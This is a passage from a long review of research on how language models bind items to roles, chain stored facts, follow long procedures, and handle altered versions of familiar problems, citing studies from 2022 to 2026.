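Every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model tested used binding IDs, and IDs taken from one task worked in others. In one question-answering task, however, a model used another mechanism. Both families consist of base models, so learning to predict text was enough to produce this kind of binding.

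Adding a tag is simpler than computing a tensor product. It works because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so Alice's tag and Bob's tag don't have to be summed into one vector.

### Longer lists and changing facts

With only two or three pairs, a model could find the right clause by its place in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether this still works in longer lists. Their design uses two texts:

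- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They took the vector at the last token of the second text and inserted it into the model's run on the first text, just before the model retrieved its answer. If the vector means "the second clause", the model should now answer "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it points directly to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie", and if it has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

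All three mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. There the positional signal was blurred and often led to a neighbouring group, while the other two mechanisms picked out single items. A formula that combined all three mechanisms matched one model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.44 for position alone and 0.50 for treating all the items as equally likely.

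A transformer needs the direct pointer because its attention only reaches backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by matching content alone. To check that the swapped vector held a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second text whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the first. The model did not say "cod" after the swap, although it did when they made the swap one layer later.

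These results may be consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that position hardly matters, despite the apparent conflict. Feng and Steinhardt moved the names after the model had computed their vectors, and by then a tag could already contain the information that its pair came second.

Training affects which mechanism a model uses. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text relied on position in lists of up to eight objects, while models also trained on images matched content. Matching content should carry over better to longer lists, because it doesn't depend on the number of items.

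Even so, models can keep track of only a limited number of pairs. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many a model can hold before its recall falls halfway to chance. In open models with up to 3 billion parameters, this number grew roughly with the 0.82 power of model size, so doubling the size raised it by about three-quarters. But size alone doesn't determine the limit. In a coarser test of larger models, the number stayed between 3 and 6 for Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached the test's maximum of 24.

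A model can attend to the correct item and still answer wrongly. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, studied 15 models on the N-back task, which requires saying whether the current item matches the one N places earlier. A transformer's attention step uses several attention heads in parallel, and each separately selects where to take information from. On most of the matches that the models missed, the heads responsible for the task had attended to the correct item, but information from other items interfered with the decision. Some theories also attribute the limits of human working memory to such interference.

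Bindings that change are harder. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models stories in which objects go into boxes, leave them or move between them. The models collected the relevant information at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than updating a record after each event. For removals, they used a tag that suppressed the object everywhere, which should cause errors if the object later turns up in another box. Tang and colleagues confirmed several failures expected from this mechanism, and cancelling the tag partly corrected them. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) similarly found that models reread a binding from the text when they need it rather than storing it in a lasting slot.

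### Learning to follow variables

A computer program binds a variable to a value by storing the value at an address in memory. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters to do something similar. Each program had 17 lines, such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", and ended with a variable whose value the network had to give. To find the value, the network had to follow a chain of up to four assignments, such as from z to q to b to 8, and ignore others that led elsewhere.

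The network learned in three phases. At first it had learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% when the network learned to pick the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. Long chains tended to begin there, so this shortcut often worked, even for programs that seemed to need several steps. Much later, accuracy rose above 99.9% on new programs.

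Wu and colleagues studied how the final network worked by running it on a copy of each program with a different starting number and transplanting activations from that run into the original run. The positions where this changed the answer showed that the number moved from one assignment to the next through successive layers. One attention head took part in the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reused an operation. Numbers and variable names also occupied separate parts of the vectors. Swapping only the number part changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name part did so in 87%.

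However, if the answer was on the first line, the network still mostly used a shortcut, copying the number straight to the end. It used the general method when the shortcut would fail, so its almost perfect score came from a combination of the two. The test programs also had chains no longer than those in training, so the result doesn't show that the network could follow a chain of any length.

### Abstract symbols and varied data

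Pretrained models can also apply a rule to items that share only their arrangement. After "cat dog dog" and then "sun hat", the next word should be "hat", because the pattern is ABB. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) identifies three kinds of attention heads in Llama3-70B that do this in stages. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads convert words into variables like A and B, according to which words are the same. Symbolic induction heads then predict the next variable, and retrieval heads in the late layers look up the word it stands for.

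The middle stage operates on variables rather than particular words, so this mechanism is close to what critics said was missing. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns to find out where such mechanisms come from. After training, they replaced the internal signal for one rule with the signal for the other, without changing the words. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the network then gave the other rule's answer.

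| What varied in training | Least varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200: about 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Share of words tied to one role | All: about 0% | None: 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words: 0% | 500 words: almost 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

All the networks in the second row were almost perfect on ordinary test problems. If each word appeared only as A or only as B in training, the network could learn which words play which role instead of learning the rule. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks trained this way failed if the vocabulary was small. The word "jump" in the SCAN experiments was similarly restricted in training.

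Architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the flip rates stayed at 90% or higher. Even a plain network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as long to learn the task. Researchers dispute whether designers have to build in structure for handling symbols. In this simple case they didn't, but they did have to supply varied data. However, the small networks developed only the first of the three kinds of heads and applied the rule by another method.

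### Tensor products in large models

McCoy and colleagues looked for Smolensky's scheme itself. They trained a separate tensor product model to imitate a network's internal vectors, replaced those vectors with the imitations, and continued running the network. In the most demanding test, they replaced the vectors for the whole problem in every layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The six tasks included arithmetic, syllogisms, short programs and turning active sentences into passive ones. On average, accuracy fell by less than 2.4 percentage points on each task.

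If the vectors are sums of products, it should also be possible to edit one part. In −2 + 3 × −4, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the product for 3 in its role and added the product for 8 in the same role, and the model's answer changed from −14 to −34. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they gave "polite" a different role, and the model continued the text as though the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as predicted 90.3% of the time.

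They also left certain combinations out of the imitations' training, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. The imitations could still produce usable vectors for those combinations, which would be impossible if the large model encoded each combination separately. This worked for almost all the networks, but not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

The results cover tasks with fixed formats, and the researchers had to choose the roles themselves. The results also describe the form of the vectors but not how the network computes them. Several related schemes would pass the same tests, so the results support the general idea of binding fillers to roles more than this particular version.

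### Learned symbols or approximations

These studies show that trained transformers have mechanisms for binding items to roles and that their answers depend on these mechanisms, which largely refutes the claim that statistical learners cannot acquire them. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, also have mechanisms for simple bindings, which is evidence against the claim that prediction alone cannot produce them. It is less clear whether the models have learned symbols in the full sense.

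On one reading, the mechanisms that bind items to roles are symbolic. Yang and colleagues conclude that abstract reasoning in neural networks depends on symbolic mechanisms that emerge in training. This would partly vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, who said that a network could be systematic by implementing a symbol system, though they did not expect networks to learn one so readily.

McCoy and colleagues favor what Smolensky called limitivism, the view that networks come close to symbol systems without fully becoming them. The 90.3% success rate fits this view, but the failures could also come from errors in the researchers' imitation of the model. Better evidence comes from a separate network that learned to reconstruct a sentence from the vector GPT-OSS computes at the sentence's full stop. Although trained only on the model's own vectors, this network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences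 from those vectors and 96% from the tensor product imitations. The imitations were apparently a cleaner version of a structure that the model represents with some noise.

An approximation may also work only in a limited range. Loo and colleagues point out that a network might learn operators that behave like logical ones only for some inputs, or whose results depend partly on the content. The shortcut in Wu and colleagues' network and the blurred positions in long lists are limits of this kind. People have such limits too, so the limits alone don't show that a network lacks symbols.

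*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, which Lake wrote with Griffiths and colleagues, examines whether human abilities show that the mind processes symbols. Cognitive scientists used to infer that it does because people combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn quickly. Neural networks now do these things too. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated, for example, had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that such behaviour is no longer good evidence that the mind processes symbols. They still think symbols are useful for describing the problems that minds solve, since both people and networks learn from symbolic systems such as language, mathematics and code.

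They don't claim that networks match people. Models trained on only as much language as a child gets are much less impressive, and some mechanisms inside LLMs stop working after small changes in syntax. They also allow that networks may produce these behaviours by implementing symbols. If so, the argument is much weaker, because networks that contain symbols can't be evidence that symbols are unnecessary. The 2026 results make this possibility more serious, though the networks' symbols seem to be approximate. McCoy is an author of both papers.

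Networks with such structure still fail tests like COGS. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional vectors only for combinations that occur in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that learns one vector for each word. Its vectors for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" come close to "queen", but if "queen" had never occurred in the training text, training would not have moved its vector there. McCoy and colleagues have not tested whether transformers fail for the same reason. If they do, a small network that has seen "hedgehog" only as a subject could handle other nouns in both roles and still fail when "hedgehog" is the object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog".

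## Chaining facts and steps

The mechanisms that bind items to roles work on the text in a model's input. Most of an LLM's knowledge, however, is stored in its weights, and many questions require combining several stored facts. "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two steps, or hops. The first goes from the song to John Lennon, the "bridge entity", whom the question doesn't name. The second goes from Lennon to Yoko Ono.

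### Two-hop questions

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions of this kind and also asked about each fact separately. They then took the questions for which a model knew both facts and counted how many it still got wrong. They called this share the compositionality gap:

gap = 1 − P(combined answer right | both single answers right).

The gap stayed at roughly 40% as the models grew. Larger models recalled more facts but became no better at combining them, according to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024). Press and colleagues narrowed the gap with a prompt that made the model write and answer follow-up questions before answering the original one.

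Questions about real people are a doubtful test, because a model may have read the combined answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, therefore trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. On the remaining pairs, the models knew the single facts and usually answered the two-hop question correctly if they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

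But the same study found that models did combine facts without writing out intermediate steps if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if one of them was real. For example, a model that had learned the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. Tests of this ability can therefore overstate it if they use real facts, or understate it if they use invented ones.

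The fixed order of a transformer's layers doesn't seem to be enough to explain this failure. The network has to find Hay before it can look up where Hay was born, so the first fact must be in an earlier layer than the second. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy would be near 50% instead of at chance. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into the early layers and the second facts into later ones, and the model still failed.

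*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different obstacle. The early layers produce a representation of Hay as an answer, but the later layers have not learned to use that representation to start another lookup. Transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer can overcome this after very long training. The researchers then taught such a network 2,000 new facts. Without further training, it could use a new fact as the first hop but not as the second. The new fact also comes first in the example with Kevin and Python, so the two studies agree on this point, even though one used a small artificial network.

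Models' ability to combine facts also depends on their training data. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. The models recalled single facts with up to 97% accuracy, but gave the birthday of a person's friend correctly only about 1% of the time. For some people, the pretraining text also included statements that combined two facts. The best of nine mixtures of such statements raised accuracy for those people to 76%, but accuracy for people who appeared only in simple biographies stayed at 1% or 2% in every mixture. Part of the 76% may be recall, since the statements that helped gave the combined fact directly, without naming the friend.

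These experiments used small models or facts added late in training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt tested large models on real facts in combinations that hardly anyone would have written down, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer immediately. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions right, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

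Gemini scored 46% and 18% until Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning completely, so there is a small chance that it sometimes used hidden reasoning. Claude Opus 4, which didn't have this problem, reached 31% and 7%, still well above GPT-4. These newer scores suggest that failures of two-hop reasoning depend at least partly on how capable the model is, although the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) calls them fundamental.

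### Reversing and comparing facts

A model can also fail with a single fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements like "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". When they asked for the composer, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When they gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. For other facts, they put the name first in training, and the model then failed to produce the name from the description, assigning the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

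The researchers also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, they then asked for the parent's famous child. GPT-4 named the child 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, but Llama base models, which had no such training, showed the same imbalance.

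The training objective helps explain this. Training on a sentence that gives Hawthorne's name before the title of the work makes the title more probable after the name, but doesn't make the name more probable after the title. A person who learns the sentence usually learns the fact in both directions, though people also find some reversals hard, such as reciting the alphabet backwards. A reversal is a fair test only if it is valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". For example, dogs are mammals, but not all mammals are dogs.

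Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested several operations on stored facts, using models trained only on text they had written. One model could give everyone's birth month with 100% accuracy. They then trained it on 25,000 answers to questions like "Was Anya born in an even month?", and it still failed on new people unless it first wrote down the month. When models compared two people on an attribute with 100 ranked values, they did barely better than guessing, even after 2.5 million training examples. Writing out steps helped with both tasks, but not with finding a person from their attributes, where accuracy was close to 0% unless the training text also gave the facts in reverse order.

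GPT-4 could tell whether two small numbers had an even sum without writing the sum down, but it had trouble telling whether a well-known person was born in an even year. Models are evidently worse at performing an operation on a fact they have to retrieve from their weights than on one given in the prompt.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, improved models' ability to reverse facts by using every training text twice, once in normal order and once backwards, while keeping names intact. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that fix reversals and found that the models seem to store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. These methods worked only when the model had to predict the name itself during training. The extra training apparently taught the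 models the missing direction without teaching them that one direction implies the other.

### Facts in the prompt

If "A is B" is in the prompt, models can usually infer that B is A. Because both names and the link between them appear before the question, attention can start from whichever name the question mentions and retrieve the other. Two-hop questions also become easier, because the network can look up both facts in the text and doesn't depend on where its weights store them. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables with all the necessary facts and repeated the problem several times. Without writing any steps, the model correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

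Smaller models can't always do this. In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens or more. He gave the models three people's birth years, told them which of these people each of three others shared a birth year with, and asked when one of the others was born. The smaller models did about as well as guessing among the three years, which would be right 33% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached only about 50%. Most of this advantage over guessing disappeared when Allen-Zhu inserted 500 tokens of unrelated text. The same models were almost perfect when the prompt gave the year directly. Llama 3.1, a model of the same size, was trained on about 15 times as much text, so these results may describe an early stage of learning.

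When a model writes a stored fact in its chain of thought, it can then use that fact as if it had been in the prompt. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this. They first taught it facts about unfamiliar categories, analogous to "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", then used reinforcement learning to reward chains of thought that recalled the relevant facts and reached the right answer. The model combined two facts about as well as it did with the whole dataset in its prompt. The learned behavior also transferred to a second dataset that was not used for reinforcement learning. Adding worked-out inferences to the training text helped only on the first dataset.

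Pure reversals remained difficult. The model's best approach was to guess a name, recall facts about that person and check whether the description matched. This worked much better than chance, but far less well than putting the fact in the prompt, because the model often made mistakes when checking. Writing out steps makes stored facts easier to combine, but the model must still retrieve each one from its weights.

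### Long procedures

Arithmetic needs little stored knowledge but many steps. In *Faith and Fate*, Nouha Dziri and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and almost never succeeded with two five-digit numbers. They drew each calculation as a graph of intermediate results, with arrows showing which results depend on which. The models they fine-tuned did well on problems of the sizes seen in training but failed on larger ones. Even when a model's answer was wrong, some of its digits were often right. For example, 347 × 268 must end in 6 because 7 × 8 = 56, and a model can learn to predict that digit without learning to multiply. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching parts of the calculation to patterns from training instead of applying the method systematically.

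Even a model that knows the method can fail on a long problem, because each step adds another chance of error. If each step is correct with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error spoils the answer, the probability of getting n steps right is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps almost never. At 99.9%, it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. A small improvement in accuracy per step therefore lets a model complete much longer tasks. A sudden drop in accuracy on longer problems doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the method.

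The formula overstates failure if a model corrects some of its mistakes. If it corrects nine out of ten before going on, an error rate of 1% per step falls to about 0.1%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. But errors can also cause more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models the simple task of looking up numbers and keeping a running total. Models made more mistakes when the earlier text contained their own mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models were much less affected. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single response.

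Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, proved a bound that doesn't assume independence. If a model has been trained on each step of a task but never on the whole task, its expected loss on the final answer is at most a constant times the sum of its expected losses on the steps. The constant depends on how many tokens each step takes, but not on how many steps there are. Roughly, the bound holds because every step before the first mistake is correct, so it is enough to know how reliable the model is after correct steps. The sum can still grow with the length of the chain, and Liang and colleagues construct a task where this is unavoidable.

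Their experiments support the idea that written steps help models recombine what they have learned. Models trained with intermediate steps could handle longer and new sequences of operations on symbols, while models trained only on questions and answers could not. Stating the current result in full at each step was important. These findings are also a reason to be careful with the small-grammar tests, in which most networks had to produce their answer directly.

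### What the theorems say

The need for written steps has a theoretical basis in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that they let a transformer solve problems that a single pass cannot. Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a more specific limit on combining two lookups. Suppose a prompt lists the parent of each of n people and then asks for somebody's grandparent. A single attention layer can't answer all such questions reliably if

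H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n,

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the length of the vector that each head passes on, and p is the number of bits in each value. The right side is about the number of bits it takes to record who is whose parent. The left side limits how much information about the list can reach the final position in one layer. The final position has to collect this information before it knows who the parent is, so it can't select the one entry it needs.

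A layer with 12 heads that each pass on 64 values of 16 bits can pass on about 12,300 bits in total, but a list of 2,000 people needs about 22,000. With a second layer, the network can find the parent first and use the result to find the grandparent. Written steps have a similar effect, because the model can write down the parent's name and then look up that person's parent.

LLMs have dozens of layers, so this theorem doesn't explain why they fail at two-hop questions. It explains even less about the failures in Allen-Zhu's experiment, where the prompt contained only six short statements. Those models had more than enough capacity for the task but apparently hadn't learned it. As Allen-Zhu puts it, "existence is cheap; learnability is everything". This also applies to the positive results about written steps, which show that a solution exists but not that training will find it. Negative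 theorems usually concern inputs that grow without limit, so they may have little bearing on problems of ordinary size.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Many people took Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) as evidence that written steps don't amount to reasoning either. In it, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

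On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on larger ones. Close to this point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving abilities beyond a certain complexity.

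Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude Opus as an author. The reply argued that the models had run out of space to write their moves, and that they could produce a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for 15 disks. It also pointed out that the study had marked models wrong on some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three.

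Lawsen later said the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. Its second objection is clearly correct, but the one about space is only partly right. If a move takes about ten tokens, the 1,023 moves for ten disks take about 10,000 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. The limit would make a full list of moves impossible from about 13 disks, but accuracy had fallen to zero before that. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give their moves in stages. But they solved very large river crossing puzzles once the researchers removed the impossible ones.

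Accumulated errors can account for part of the collapse. A model that gets 99% of moves right would complete the 255 moves for eight disks about 8% of the time and the 1,023 moves for ten disks about 0.003% of the time. But accumulated errors can't explain why Claude made up to about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi and failed after about four in a river crossing that needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains few examples of the larger river crossings, which would fit the view that the models relied on familiar solutions.

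Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. In their system, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, each call to a language model chooses only the next move. Several calls vote on it until one answer is ahead by k votes. If each vote is independently right with probability p and there are only two candidates, the correct one wins with probability

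1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With 99% accuracy and a lead of four votes, the system would choose the wrong move about once in 100 million decisions, so it would complete the whole puzzle about 99% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues gave the models the strategy, and a program kept track of the disks, so the success should be credited to the whole system, as with the harnesses of Zhang and colleagues. This result doesn't show that a model could solve the puzzle alone, but it does show that occasional errors in individual steps don't limit how long a procedure can be.

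### Does reinforcement learning teach new combinations?

Reasoning models acquire much of their skill at long problems through reinforcement learning. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues examined whether this training teaches models anything new by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but when given hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more problems.

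This can happen if training makes rare successes common. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts will solve it at least once in 256 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Reinforcement learning could raise its success rate on a single attempt from 1% to 90% without making any new problem solvable. Allen-Zhu also thinks such training mostly sharpens existing skills, but notes evidence that prolonged training can extend them. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples early in pretraining.

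The distinction between sharpening and learning is less clear for combinations of skills, since a new combination consists of old parts. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of functions that transform strings, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required two of them in succession. The model became better at longer combinations it had never practised. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't have this effect.

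*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on what each stage of training can contribute. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on complete solutions, but if two steps always occur together, nothing in the training pushes the model to learn them as separate skills. In reinforcement learning, the model produces varied attempts, and training reinforces the steps that occur more often in successful ones. It cannot reinforce a step that never occurs. Suppose a useful step occurs in 10% of attempts, and attempts succeed 50% of the time with it and 10% without it. The step will then appear in about 36% of the successful attempts, so training makes it more common.

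This may help explain why results conflict. Reinforcement learning can produce combinations that were not in the training examples, but only if the model occasionally finds them. In *Select and Improve*, reinforcement learning achieved nothing until fine-tuning had included some two-part problems. Kong and colleagues got the best results on new combinations when fine-tuning covered all the individual skills within longer solutions and reinforcement learning then concentrated on combinations that fine-tuning had left out. When they excluded a skill from reinforcement learning, practising it in isolation afterwards didn't make up for this, but practising combinations that used it did. This agrees with what He and colleagues found with operations on data structures.

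The latter also compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions that a program had generated. Fine-tuning worked well on problems of the same sizes as those in the training data, but performance fell sharply on larger ones, where reinforcement learning did better. So the kind of training affects how well a skill carries over to larger problems, even when both models write out their steps. These experiments support the middle form of the critics' claim, that prediction needs help from other training, more than the strong form. But Yue and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining had already made correct solutions to many problems possible, though unlikely.

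### Mathematical proofs in 2026

The most demanding test of long chains of reasoning comes from mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s.

The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent of a matrix, which look almost the same. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both are sums of a very large number of products, and they differ only in the signs. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant of an n × n matrix grows only polynomially with n. The proofs establish that this is not true of the permanent.

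Nobody had solved the problem before, so the usual worry about testing models trained on the web, that they memorized the answer, does not apply. Both proofs also have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof and rejects it if any step is invalid. The proofs therefore refute any claim that systems built on language models cannot manipulate long formal structures or combine known ideas into something new.

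The proofs are weaker evidence about how reliably the systems do this. A published proof may follow many failed attempts, and a proof checker can separate the one that works from the rest. The proofs also don't show that text prediction alone was enough. Current frontier models go through extensive reinforcement learning, write long chains of thought and can work as agents with tools. So the proofs could refute the strong form of the critics' claim, as applied to whole systems, without refuting the middle form. To test the middle form, researchers would have to give the underlying base models the same problems, the same number of attempts and the same proof checker.

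## Familiar problems with a changed condition

Most questions people ask language models resemble something in the training text, so a correct answer may come from recall. To separate recall from reasoning, researchers change one condition in a familiar problem so that the wording stays almost the same but the answer, or the way to reach it, is different. A model that relies on the wording will tend to repeat the old solution.

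In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed one number in a well-known puzzle about 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two, so the difference between any two counts changes by 0 or 3. To end with one colour, the other two counts must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3. Here the differences are 2, 2 and 4. Changing 13 to 15 makes the puzzle trivial, because each purple chameleon can meet a different yellow one and they all turn maroon.

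OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that all the chameleons in the altered puzzle could become maroon, but it reused the argument from the original puzzle. It showed only that the argument no longer rules out this outcome, which doesn't prove that the chameleons can reach it. A correct answer to an altered problem can therefore come from a recalled solution.

### Earlier tests and newer models

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman, a co-author of the 2016 paper with Lake, altered stories that psychologists use to test theory of mind. In a standard story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and someone who reads the label without looking inside should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. GPT-4 later did as well as people on standard stories about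 false beliefs, but its training data probably included those stories, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested reasoning models on altered stories like Ullman's and found that reasoning makes models more robust to such changes.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on tasks whose usual assumptions had been changed, such as addition in base 9, where 25 + 36 is 62 because you carry at nine instead of ten. As the numbers grew longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases, which suggests that familiarity helped. But models that did better on the usual tasks mostly did better on the changed ones too, so some of their skill transferred. The researchers concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

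The probability of the answer matters as well. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that models trained to predict text would do better when the correct answer was common text, even on tasks with only one correct answer. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30, but only 17% of the time when there were 29, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). The number 30 is more common in text. Bayes' rule gives a possible explanation:

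P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) · P(answer).

If a model counted perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second would make no difference. But suppose a model counts unreliably and gives 29 a weight of 0.6 and 30 a weight of 0.4, while 30 is five times as common in text. It would then answer 30 with probability (0.4 · 5) / (0.4 · 5 + 0.6), or about 77%.

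The same researchers tested an early version of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Unlike earlier models, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as reliably (99.9%) as from the first letters (100%). However, its accuracy at decoding a simple cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. Training for reasoning had helped a great deal with unusual tasks, but the model was still more accurate when the correct answer was more probable.

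Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Accuracy fell fairly consistently across 25 models, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning. Adding one clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

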